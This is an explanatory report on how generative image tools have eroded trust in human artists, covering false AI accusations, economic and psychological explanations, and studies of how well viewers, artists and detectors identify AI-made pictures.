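# "Is this AI?": how generative image tools have affected trust in human artists

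## What image generators changed for artists and their audiences

Image generators are programs that make a picture from a written description or another image. They reached the general public in 2022, and within a few years many viewers could no longer tell their output from human work. Clients now ask artists who do not use these programs for proof that a person drew the picture, and online commenters point to details such as an odd-looking hand as signs of AI. Artists who are wrongly suspected can lose customers or be excluded from a community. For example, the moderators of r/Art, a large art forum on Reddit, banned an illustrator whose painting looked to them like AI work.

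### How the tools work and where they came from

An image generator is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes training in general terms as starting with random weights and adjusting them slightly with each example to improve the network's performance. Stable Diffusion, a generator from the British company Stability AI, starts each picture with an image of pure random noise. The trained network removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's text (the prompt), until a picture that fits the text remains. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave this account in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), and noted that the finished model does not store its training pictures, although they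 indirectly control much of what it can do.

Those pictures came from the web. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which a German non-profit appears to have compiled by filtering a public archive of web pages. Most of the people who made the pictures were not asked for permission. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) reports that a large portion of the LAION images came from commercial image-hosting sites without the owners' consent. The practice was older than LAION. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) counted 123,403 pictures with licence information in an image collection from 2017, and only about 5% of them carried an unrestricted or US government licence.

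OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened its test version to everyone in July, and Stable Diffusion followed in August (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024, *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*). A few days after Midjourney opened, its chief executive, David Holz, said it had several hundred thousand customers making millions of images a day, the news site The Decoder reported. People could also download Stable Diffusion and run it at home, unlike the other two. Stability AI advertised that it could make 512 by 512 pixel pictures in a few seconds on a consumer graphics card. By October the company's founder claimed that its web version alone had 1.5 million users, who had made 170 million images. Generated pictures have since improved so much that people cannot reliably tell them from human-made ones, according to *Beauty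 Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026).

### What a finished picture used to show

Before 2022, a viewer who came across a well-painted portrait online could infer that someone had probably spent hours on it, and years before that learning how light falls on skin. The inference could be wrong, since people also traced photographs and stole each other's files, but it was hard to keep posting convincing work without the skill to make it.

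Working artists built careers on that inference. *Glaze* (2023), which presents a tool to protect artists' styles from imitation, includes a survey of 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or part-time professional artists. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 55% of those believed reducing their online presence would significantly affect their careers. Artists gathered followers through their online galleries, where clients and art directors (the people who hire illustrators for publishers and studios) could also judge someone they had never met.

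Artists' dependence on trust is clearest in commissions, pictures that clients order from an artist, often online and for personal use, such as a birthday present or an avatar of a character the client invented. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in a Chinese community that trades in anime-style commissions. Prices there vary widely, and artists with larger followings can generally charge more. Clients knew about image generators but still paid people, because they valued the labour and care in the work and saw talking with the artist as part of the purchase. Drawing on earlier research into craft markets, Shen and colleagues argue that these clients buy both an image and an assurance that it reflects the skills the artist claims to have. Clients had few ways to check this, because most drawing happens in private and they had to judge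 mainly from the finished picture.

Anyone can now type a sentence into an image generator and get, within seconds, the kind of polished picture that used to take days. An artist may still spend days on a portrait, but the portrait alone no longer shows this. A flaw that looks typical of a generator, however, can still make viewers suspect that the artist used one.

Artists have noticed that people look at their work differently. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists recruited between October 2025 and January 2026. One illustrator described online audiences as "looking at art less to enjoy it" and more to work out whether AI made it. Another respondent had seen other artists falsely accused and now records the making of most pieces as proof. Jobs are also at stake. An illustrator wrote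 that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone caught with AI art. Recordings of an artist at work, sketches, layered files and livestreams are all process evidence. Artists now need this evidence to show what the finished picture used to show by itself, and those who never kept any have none for their older work.

In their study of Reddit's art forums, Matatov and colleagues counted posts whose makers said that AI had produced the picture, and separately counted posts where a commenter alleged it. They did not try to establish which pictures really came from a generator, so the count of accusations measures suspicion and is at best an indirect guide to how much AI work a forum contains. A maker's silence about AI is ambiguous, because it could come from an artist who drew everything by hand or from one who is hiding the use of a generator. Chen and colleagues point out that art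 outside the laboratory rarely comes with a label that people can trust, so viewers decide for themselves who made it.

### Three complaints: consent, lost work and deception

Artists' anger at image generators became a public campaign in December 2022 with the protest on the portfolio site ArtStation. The campaign combines complaints about training without consent, lost work and deception. These complaints have different remedies, and some artists make only one of them.

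The consent complaint is about how companies built the models. According to the New York University law journal JIPEL, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen found that entering her name as a prompt in Stable Diffusion produced new images in her style. In January 2023 she and several other artists filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art platform DeviantArt, and the case now also names the company Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the date of the next major hearing, with no trial date set. In London, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training partway through the trial, acknowledging that it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Neither court has yet ruled on whether it was lawful to train on artists' pictures without asking.

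The complaint about lost work is about competition from image generators, regardless of what data they were trained on. In the *Glaze* survey, 97% of artists expected AI imitation to reduce job security for some of their colleagues. Three years later, 54% of respondents to a survey by Jiang and colleagues said that generative AI had reduced their income. That figure probably overstates how common such losses are across the profession, because the researchers recruited largely through artists' own networks and presented the survey as a study of workplace impacts. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views.

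Makers deceive their audience when they post or sell an AI-generated picture as something they drew themselves. This was the main grievance in the commission community that Shen and colleagues studied. Members cared less about the technology itself than about people misrepresenting the time and effort behind a drawing.

An image generator can address one of these complaints without resolving the others. In 2023, Getty launched a generator trained on licensed pictures from its own library. The licensing largely meets the objection about consent, but an illustrator can still lose a job to the tool, and a user can pass off its output as handmade just as easily as Midjourney's.

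Artists' opinions come apart in the same way. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed the answers of 252 practising artists in the United States, about a fifth of whom (55) regarded AI art as both a threat to art workers and a positive development. The answers fell into 137 different combinations. In the most common one, which only 18 people shared, an artist saw AI as both threatening and useful, wanted makers to disclose its use, and would have donated their own work as training data for nothing. Such a person has no quarrel with training as long as nobody lies about the result. (Most of the sample were painters and photographers, and only six were illustrators, so the proportions may not carry over to the commission trade.)

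This report focuses on deception because it is the complaint that casts doubt on artists who have never used an image generator. An illustrator who loses a contract to Midjourney loses income, but nobody thinks less of the drawings. Once clients know that some sellers pass off generated pictures as their own work, they have reason to wonder about every seller. Consent and lost work matter here mainly because they help explain why an accusation of AI use carries so much moral weight among artists. Many of them believe that a colleague who secretly uses a generator has both misled a client and profited from a tool trained on other artists' pictures without permission.

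### Generated and assisted work

People who answer yes to "Did you use AI?" may have worked in very different ways. In AI-generated work, a model made all or most of the finished picture, while in AI-assisted work, a person made the picture and used a model for some step, such as finding a reference for a pose or extending a background.

Much AI assistance is mundane. One of the few artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues who chose to use visual AI mentioned Photoshop's generative fill and crop tools. Another respondent, who did not want to use such tools at all, complained about having to keep turning off new features in the program. A 3D artist who does not use image generators had received generated images from clients as a starting point for the job. If the artist then builds the piece by hand, the work is AI-assisted, even though the client ran the generator.

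Communities have not agreed on which uses of AI are acceptable. The community that Shen and colleagues describe strongly discouraged AI and expected artists to oppose it in public, but its members disputed whether artists could use a generator for ideas or pose references, trace its output, or paint with automated brushes. Members seem to have based their views on whether human skill and judgement stayed central to the work. That standard is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree, so honest people can disagree about the same picture.

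### Two errors and who pays for them

People who judge a picture's origin can miss undisclosed AI use or wrongly accuse an artist of it. Shen and colleagues treat protecting against these two errors as aims that a community has to balance.

When AI use goes unnoticed, clients pay extra for labour that nobody performed. Those who commission work also often hand over sketches or designs for their own characters, and members of the Chinese community worried that artists would feed these into a model without permission. Honest artists are harmed less visibly, when they lose orders to rivals who can deliver in an afternoon by using a generator.

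A false accusation harms the accused artist most, and the accuser usually risks much less. Even if people eventually believe the artist, he or she has lost hours finding old files and answering strangers, and some people who saw the accusation will never see the response.

Missing fewer generated pictures tends to mean wrongly flagging more human ones, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forum receives 1,000 pictures, 100 of them generated and 900 made by people. Its members catch 80% of the generated pictures and wrongly flag 10% of the human ones, which is their false positive rate. They will accuse the makers of 170 pictures, and 90 of those accusations will be false. If the members become more suspicious, they might catch 95% of the generated pictures but wrongly flag 25% of the human ones. They would then miss only five generated pictures but falsely accuse the makers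 of 225 human ones. The number of false accusations is large partly because most of the pictures are human work, so even a modest false positive rate affects many people.

AI-assisted work makes the errors harder to count. If an illustrator draws a figure by hand and fills in the sky with Photoshop's generator, a commenter who calls the picture AI-generated is wrong, since a person made most of it. But posting the picture on a forum that forbids any use of AI would still break the rules, and delivering it to a client who paid for a picture drawn entirely by hand would still mislead the client.

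## Why suspicion of AI can harm artists who do not use it

Suspicion can cost artists money even if nobody accuses them. A client who has heard that many sellers secretly use generators may offer less to all of them, or stop ordering. Economists can explain this with a model of markets in which buyers cannot check what they are getting. Other explanations, from psychology and sociology, are that viewers value the labour behind a picture, that artists use accusations to settle who belongs among them, and that public alarm about AI has become a moral panic. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about whom people accuse and what would help.

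### Hidden quality and the market for "lemons"

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how good used cars can disappear from a market. The owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for many owners of good cars. They keep their cars, the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and buyers offer even less.

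In Akerlof's extreme example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At every other price, too, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

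Pictures fit this model if clients care who made them but cannot tell by looking. Suppose a client values a human-made picture at 100 and an AI-generated one at 20, and believes that a share p of the pictures on offer is AI-generated. The most the client will pay is

100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 100 − 80p.

An artist who needs at least 70 per picture leaves once clients believe that more than three in eight pictures come from a generator (p > 0.375).

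Buyers in Akerlof's model know the true share of lemons, but clients base their offers only on what they believe the share to be. Suppose that 100 people sell pictures in a community and ten of them secretly use generators, but clients think that 40 do. Clients will pay 68. If 75 of the 90 honest artists won't sell for less than 70, they will leave. Ten of the remaining 25 sellers use generators, which is 40%, so the clients' mistaken belief has become true.

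Akerlof wrote that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", and he counted this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. His remedies included guarantees, licences and brand names. Brand names let disappointed customers punish a seller by not coming back. An artist's name can work like a brand, but a generated portrait doesn't break down as a bad car does, so clients who unknowingly bought one may never find out. Clients therefore often have little to go on except rumours and accusations.

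*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an early study, used data from China's leading art outsourcing platform to examine the leak of an advanced anime image generator, which affected only the market for "tachie", or standing character illustrations. Prices there fell, but orders and total revenue rose. In a lemons market, orders should have fallen too. Cheaper production may have let sellers fill orders that nobody would have placed at the old price. Some honest artists could still have left the market if sellers using generators gained more orders than those artists gave up.

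### Proof and who pays for it

Artists can try to escape the common price by proving that they drew the picture. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such proof is informative, using the example of employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. A degree can separate able applicants from the rest only if able people can get one with less money, time or effort. If getting a degree takes the same money, time and effort for everyone, everyone has the same reason to get one.

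A polished picture used to be evidence of skill because trained people could make one much more easily than untrained people could. Image generators removed that difference. Evidence of how a picture was made can restore it, since an artist who is already drawing only has to record the screen, while someone who typed a prompt would have to fake the whole process.

In the example above, suppose clients pay 100 for a picture with proof and 20 for one without. The proof keeps cheats out if faking it costs them more than 80. If an honest artist spends 15 on recording and storing the evidence, the artist keeps 85. If clients instead accepted pictures without proof and believed that 10% were generated, they would pay 92, so requiring proof leaves the artist 7 worse off. If they believed that 37.5% were generated, they would pay only 70, and requiring proof would leave the artist 15 better off.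 Honest artists therefore gain from a system of proof only if it costs them less than 80p, where p is the share of pictures without proof that clients would otherwise believe were generated. But an artist cannot opt out alone, because clients now treat a picture without proof as generated and offer 20.

Spence reached a similar result for job applicants. In his numerical example, if half of the applicants are able, even the able ones end up worse off than if nobody had needed a degree. Raising the required level of education further takes more effort without sorting people any better. Similarly, if sketches were already enough to keep cheats out of a community, demanding layered files and then a live drawing session would only add work. The stricter demands have some value if generators can make convincing sketches too.

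Artists cannot acquire some evidence after the fact. Established illustrators may have a portfolio they can prove they posted before 2022, but someone who started last year never will. Such a portfolio is a good example of what Spence called "indices", visible characteristics that people cannot change. Spence also noted that an employer whose beliefs drive a group out of the market gets no new experience that might correct those beliefs. Similarly, an art director who drops a suspected illustrator will not see how that person works on the next job.

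### The value of labour and authenticity

The lemons example assumes that clients value a human-made picture at 100 and a generated one at 20, even if they cannot tell the two apart. One possible reason, proposed by psychologists, is the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge a thing's quality by the work that seems to have gone into it.

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues tested whether people value art more when they think it took longer to make. They showed participants two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. They told half the participants that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had taken longer. In another experiment, readers rated a poem more highly if they believed the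 poet had spent longer on it. A 2023 replication reproduced the result for the paintings but had mixed results with the poem, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replication studies.

The heuristic also depends on what people think art requires. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) presented some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. The two groups drew different conclusions from the same information about effort. A picture made from a typed prompt looks poor by either standard. But when a human artist finishes a portrait in an hour, someone who believes in talent may admire it, while someone who believes in effort may start to wonder how the artist did it.

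Effort does not fully explain why people prefer an original to a perfect copy. In five experiments with hypothetical scenarios, *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) found support for two other reasons. People value an original as a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. Those told that two artists had painted it by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those told that one artist had copied the other gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one. In another experiment, with 256 people, participants valued a bronze sculpture much more if they read that the sculptor had worked on it by hand rather than with machinery. Whether the work was done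 by hand or with machinery mattered far less for a craftsman's furniture.

An artist's physical touch can hardly matter for a commission delivered as a digital file. *The Mind in the Object* is more relevant to such work because its experiments varied whether an object was handmade, machine-made, analog or digital, and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. They supported the idea that people value symbolic objects as expressions of a human mind, and neither physical touch nor creative performance could explain the results. If that is right, a digital illustration can lose value when viewers merely suspect that software produced it.

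Scholars disagree about whether people are right to care about authenticity in art. Adler (2023), in a law review article on the art market, calls authenticity "a mutually agreed upon fiction" that the market uses to create value in a world of copies. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that, even if belief in the artist's touch rests on magical thinking, it does not clearly lead people to wrong judgements about art. Whichever view is right, an illustrator suspected of using AI loses out as long as the audience cares.

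### Accusations and who belongs

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for the ways a group decides who counts as a member and whose work counts as genuine. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in the 1980s to describe how scientists set science apart from other claims to knowledge. Illustrators mostly lack the licences that mark who is a doctor, lawyer or barber, but a public stand against AI can partly serve the same purpose.

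The Chinese commission community expects its artists to oppose AI publicly, and its history may help to explain why. Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that many commission communities inherited their norms from fan cultures in which people gave art as gifts. Members of these communities see social and moral value in creative labour, and artists often describe payment as covering their labour and materials, not as profit. Someone who secretly sells generated pictures in such a community cheats the client and also breaks a condition of membership.

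Professional artists also feel pressure from their peers. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, a tattoo artist described a shop that was "pretty vocally opposed" to generative AI, although not everyone there agreed. Avoiding generative AI can also attract clients. An illustrator and comics artist in the survey wrote that many clients came partly because the artist did not use it, and another illustrator said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

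Driving out sellers who hide their use of generators protects other sellers' prices because it lowers the actual share of generated pictures. But public accusations may raise the share that clients believe is generated. If accusations raise clients' estimate from 30% to 40%, the price in the lemons example falls from 76 to 68, and artists who need at least 70 leave the market, even if every accusation was false.

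It is hard to show that a given accusation is boundary work, because an artist who exposes a suspected cheat may want to defend the group's standing or may just want to stop a client from paying for work that nobody did. Cases in which a maker discloses AI use are more informative, because any punishment must have a reason other than deception.

### Moral panic and real losses

A moral panic is public outrage at a supposed threat to society's values that is far out of proportion to the actual harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic 1972 account, the media exaggerate a minor incident and public figures condemn those they hold responsible. Experts then propose remedies, and authorities bring in measures that often outlast the panic. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils". They usually come from a marginal group, and blaming them distracts from the deeper causes of people's anxiety.

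Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply this account to the backlash against AI, with two changes. Much of the alarm comes from the heads of AI companies, who benefit when their products seem powerful enough to be dangerous, and the target is an imaginary, hyper-capable machine instead of a group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" covers too many technologies to be a useful target, and that protesting against all of it at once unintentionally supports the companies' own story and distracts from specific harms.

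They describe artists as caught between employers, including some in video games, who push them to use AI to work faster, and the need to avoid it "at all costs" to keep their credibility. The survey by Jiang and colleagues offers some support. Respondents split roughly evenly among those whose bosses or clients encouraged AI, those whose bosses or clients discouraged it, and those who reported neither. A third said that people now expected them to finish work sooner. An illustrator could plausibly have one client who sets deadlines with AI in mind and another who bans it.

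Luccioni and LaCroix's examples of accusations are mostly about writers. Suspected authors have lost book deals and places on prize lists, and the accusations have disproportionately hurt Black and other nonwhite authors, and new authors without a recognisable style. Illustrators may face the same pattern, but these examples do not establish it. The examples fit Cohen's original account better than the revised one, because the victims are people with little standing rather than an imaginary machine.

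Artists may be angry because they are losing work. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 75% of artists said that generative AI had reduced their job security or the stability of their clientele, 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. These are self-reports from a sample that probably leans towards artists with strong complaints, but some describe specific losses, and one art director wrote "They fired me".

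The reply works against anyone who thinks that artists' fears are imaginary. It is weaker against Luccioni and LaCroix, who call the underlying anxieties "genuine and justified" and themselves list job losses among artists. They object to the target of the anger. Real losses also don't show that a particular picture came from a generator, so a community can be right that generators are destroying its members' livelihoods and still accuse the wrong people.

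### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Prices fall for all artists whom clients cannot tell apart as clients come to believe that AI is common, whatever its true share. Credible proof restores them. | Artists still earn less after clients accept their proof. |
| Effort and authenticity | People rate the same picture lower if they believe a generator made it, even when they are not buying. AI assistance costs an artist less than full generation. | Beliefs about who made a picture do not change its ratings. |
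| Boundary work | Fellow artists make many of the accusations, and they also punish colleagues who disclose AI use. | Communities accept AI use as long as makers disclose it. |
| Moral panic | Accusations surge after publicised scandals without a similar rise in hidden AI use, and fall mainly on artists with little standing. | Accusations rise and fall with hidden AI use. |

The moral panic prediction is the hardest to test, because it requires an estimate of how much AI use artists hide. The other explanations can be tested by looking at what happens when an artist openly says that a generator painted the background. The client knows what they are buying, so hidden quality cannot explain a penalty. If viewers like the picture less, effort and authenticity are the likelier reason. If other artists expel the artist from their forum, that looks more like boundary work.

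## Tests of whether people and software can identify AI pictures

In most tests, ordinary viewers correctly identify whether a person or a generator made a picture slightly more often than they would by guessing. They therefore do a little better than the buyers in Akerlof's model, who learn nothing about a particular car by looking at it. Professional artists do clearly better than ordinary viewers, and the best AI detectors (software that estimates from a finished picture whether a model made it) do better still. But ordinary viewers, artists and all but the best software also call many human pictures AI-generated. Ordinary viewers seem especially prone to this mistake with digital art, which includes the illustrations that people commission online.

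### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. He received answers from 11,123 people. He called the exercise the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's.

For the test described in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander planned to use five human and five AI-generated pictures in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. He received so many good AI submissions that he expanded the set to 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. The human works included paintings by Gauguin and Basquiat and illustrations by living digital artists. Alexander rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided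 the glossy look of DALL-E, which he thought everyone already recognised. He also avoided human pictures with readable text or tangled poses, because generators of the time handled these badly and their presence would have shown that a person made the picture.

The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues calculated from the published answers that respondents mistook 42% of the AI-generated pictures for human work. Respondents mistook 37% of the human pictures for AI-generated ones.

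The test was harder than everyday viewing in 2024 because Alexander screened out defects that many AI pictures still had. People would have caught AI pictures more easily elsewhere, but they were not necessarily less likely to suspect human ones. They missed 42% of the AI pictures in the test and would probably miss more today, since generators have improved.

The respondents were volunteer readers of one blog. A third had a negative opinion of AI art on artistic grounds, and 42% had a positive one. Professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which is very unlikely to happen by luck even among 11,000 people. For most respondents, the method they used made little difference. Those who mainly looked for small errors, such as wrong hands, averaged 62%, and those who mainly treated good or creative art as human averaged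 59%.

A digital artist who tried an early version of the test told Alexander that *Ancient Gate*, an AI-generated picture of a ruined gateway, was given away by details that had no logic. The ornaments did not resemble anything, even a worn-down version of something, and discs that should have matched had different sizes and colours. She said human artists tend to leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. Only 9% of respondents thought a person had made the picture.

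### Tests with other pictures

Several tests with photographs have given similar results. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people who played an online game in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time. They recognised 63% of the AI images, and the published totals imply that they recognised about 60% of the real ones.

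Accuracy depends heavily on which pictures people see. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, but their accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%. Pavão deliberately used difficult images in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), and the 165 users averaged only 54%, spending about seven seconds on each image. In Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, the researcher Matt Groh suggests that people scrolling through social media could miss fakes that they would catch with closer attention.

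People with technical education can also struggle to identify AI pictures. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science to pick out pictures made by DALL-E 2. Under some conditions, they did no better than chance. The sample was small, though, and the generator dates from 2022.

### Human pictures that people take for AI

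Alexander had warned respondents not to judge by style, but they did. He calculated that if half the pictures in each style had been made by humans and half by AI, respondents would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century art human and 31% of the digital art human.

Chen and colleagues list the answers for every picture. Seven of the 24 human works are contemporary digital illustrations, and on average 58% of respondents called these AI-generated, compared with 28% for the other seventeen. Respondents were most often wrong about *Giant Ship*, an illustration by Mitchell Stuart, which 84% called AI-generated. A neon-coloured picture of a Ferrari was next at 77%, and respondents split almost evenly on a picture of the anime character Hatsune Miku. The difference between the digital illustrations and the other human works is large, but seven pictures are too few to give a reliable rate for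 digital art in general.

Respondents sometimes mistook the work of prestigious older artists for AI pictures. Among the Impressionist-style pictures, most thought that the only human painting, a village scene by Gauguin, was AI-generated and that the others were human work. About 60% thought a generator had made an 1827 painting by Ingres. Alexander had included it partly to see whether people would mistake its Greek lettering for the gibberish that generators often produced. A few respondents insisted that the bad anatomy in a 1515 painting of the dead Christ proved that it was AI-generated.

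Viewers' idea of what AI art looks like may be changing. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, people tend to assume that AI art is abstract, with artificial colours and regular shapes. The review raises the possibility that this belief comes from early AI images. Alexander's respondents did not share it, since 79% of them thought a human had made an abstract work by Paul Klee, and 74% thought so of one by Joan Miró. Their suspicion of digital illustration is closer to Roca and colleagues' suggestion about photographs, that people have come to associate AI with an over-refined, studio-quality look. In that study, the three images players misjudged most often were all real photographs with unusual light and colours. Only 12.6% of players recognised the most misjudged one, a picture of American soldiers in Afghanistan,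 as real.

Respondents to the AI Art Turing Test could explain their answers for six of the pictures, and Chen and colleagues searched about 49,000 of these explanations for keywords. Respondents called the picture AI-generated 72% of the time when they used phrases such as "too perfect" or "too clean", and 67% of the time when they mentioned hands, errors or inconsistencies. A keyword search misreads some answers, since a mention of hands need not be a complaint, but the figures suggest that both polish and mistakes can lead people to suspect an artist of using AI.

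### Favourites and the belief in a human maker

After judging whether the pictures were made by humans or AI, respondents named a favourite. Chen and colleagues studied the 9,152 respondents who had judged the picture they named. These respondents judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to rule out two simple explanations: that some people call most pictures human, and that some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Their statistical model therefore predicts each answer from three things:

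chance of answering "human" = the respondent's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + a bonus if the picture is the respondent's favourite

Respondents were an estimated 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. For example, if 55% of people call a river scene human-made, and one respondent calls pictures human-made 10 points more often than average, the model predicts a 65% chance that this respondent will call the scene human-made, or about 87% if it is their favourite.

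The bonus was positive for all 50 pictures and nearly the same for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4). Among respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, it was 22.6 points. It therefore can't come only from people recognising famous paintings they love. It also isn't mainly caused by people calling everything in their preferred style human, because it was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human.

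The comparison cannot show whether people like a picture because they think a person made it or think a person made it because they like it. Respondents chose their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they may have picked from the ones they already believed people had made. Or they may have reasoned that a person must have made any picture that moved them. Something about a picture, such as a sense that every detail was deliberate, may also make a particular viewer both like it and credit it to a person. The model controls for each respondent's general tendencies and for how respondents in general react to each picture, but not for one person's reaction to one picture.

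Asking people to rate a work before they guess who made it does not show whether liking the work affects the guess. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems and then guessed who wrote them. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit the poem to a human. But readers could have suspected a machine before rating the poem. In experiments, labelling a picture as AI-made lowers its ratings, so belief can affect liking. To test whether liking affects belief, researchers would have to change how much people like a picture without changing the picture.

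If disliking a picture makes people suspect that it is AI-generated, artists whose work is unpopular will face more accusations, regardless of how they made it. If the suspicion comes first and causes the dislike, a rumour can spoil a picture for people who would otherwise have enjoyed it.

People who dislike AI art also choose AI pictures as favourites and mistake them for human work. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Of the critics who chose one, 80% believed that a person had made it, compared with 56% of enthusiasts. This was partly because the critics' AI favourites looked more human to everyone. When Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on the same pictures, critics were still about 9 points more likely to believe that their AI favourite was human. Critics did slightly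 better than enthusiasts on the test as a whole, with 63.9% right against 60.3%, so the difference was not simply due to a poorer ability to identify AI pictures.

In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) showed 201 British adults 40 images in five styles, including Impressionism and traditional Japanese art. Half the images came from Midjourney. Participants rated the likely origin of each image from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI). The AI images averaged 41.7 and the human ones 43.3, so participants thought the AI images were very slightly more likely to be human-made.

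Participants also liked the AI images more, rating them an average of 59 out of 100, against 47 for the human ones. Yet the more strongly they believed AI had made an image, the less they liked it, whatever its real source. The higher ratings do not mean that people generally prefer AI art, because Grassini and Koivisto repeated their prompts until they had acceptable AI images but chose the human works through image searches without considering how attractive they were.

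### Professional artists and AI detectors

The most detailed test of artists and software together appears in *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024). Fifty-three artists supplied 280 of their own works in seven styles, including anime, fantasy, sketches and watercolour, and the researchers added 350 pictures from five generators. They tested 177 online workers, nearly all of them non-artists; 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media; and 13 well-known artists with experience in spotting AI pictures.

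Excluding answers of "not sure", the online workers were right 59% of the time, the professionals 75% and the experts 83%. The professionals did best on cartoons, fantasy and anime (about 80%) and worst on oil and acrylic paintings (66%). Other artists therefore seem to be much better than the general public at judging whether an accused illustrator used AI, though they still wrongly flagged 24% of the human pictures.

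The experts wrongly flagged 21% of the human pictures as AI, hardly fewer than the other professionals, although they caught many more AI pictures. They had learned to look for inconsistencies, but human artists make those too. In one human painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch did not quite line up with the latch, and experts took this as a sign of AI. When the researchers told them the answers, many were frustrated and attributed such details to the artist's inexperience or inattention. Experts may therefore be most likely to mistake beginners' work for AI, because beginners make more of these mistakes.

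Software varied even more than people. Among commercial detectors, Hive missed 3% of the AI pictures and flagged none of the human works, Optic missed 1% but flagged 24% of human works, and Illuminarty flagged 67% of human works. One version of a research detector called DIRE flagged 99% of them. Ha and colleagues attribute its failure to its training images, such as bedrooms and faces, which were a poor match for art. A screenshot of a detector's verdict posted in a comment is therefore weak evidence unless readers know which detector was used and how it performs on that kind of picture.

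Hive did not mislabel any of about 280 human-made pictures as AI, but its true false positive rate could still be around 1%. When Ha and colleagues combined Hive with one human expert per picture and followed whichever was more confident, the false positive rate rose to 8% and overall accuracy fell from 98% to 92%.

Ha and colleagues also tested two kinds of mixed work. The first was 40 AI-generated pictures that artists had painted over, which people and detectors still frequently labelled as AI. The second was 70 human works whose resolution had been increased with an AI tool, which they mostly accepted as human. The second result is reassuring for artists who use AI only to enlarge or sharpen a finished piece, but neither test covered harder cases, such as a hand-drawn figure in front of a generated sky.

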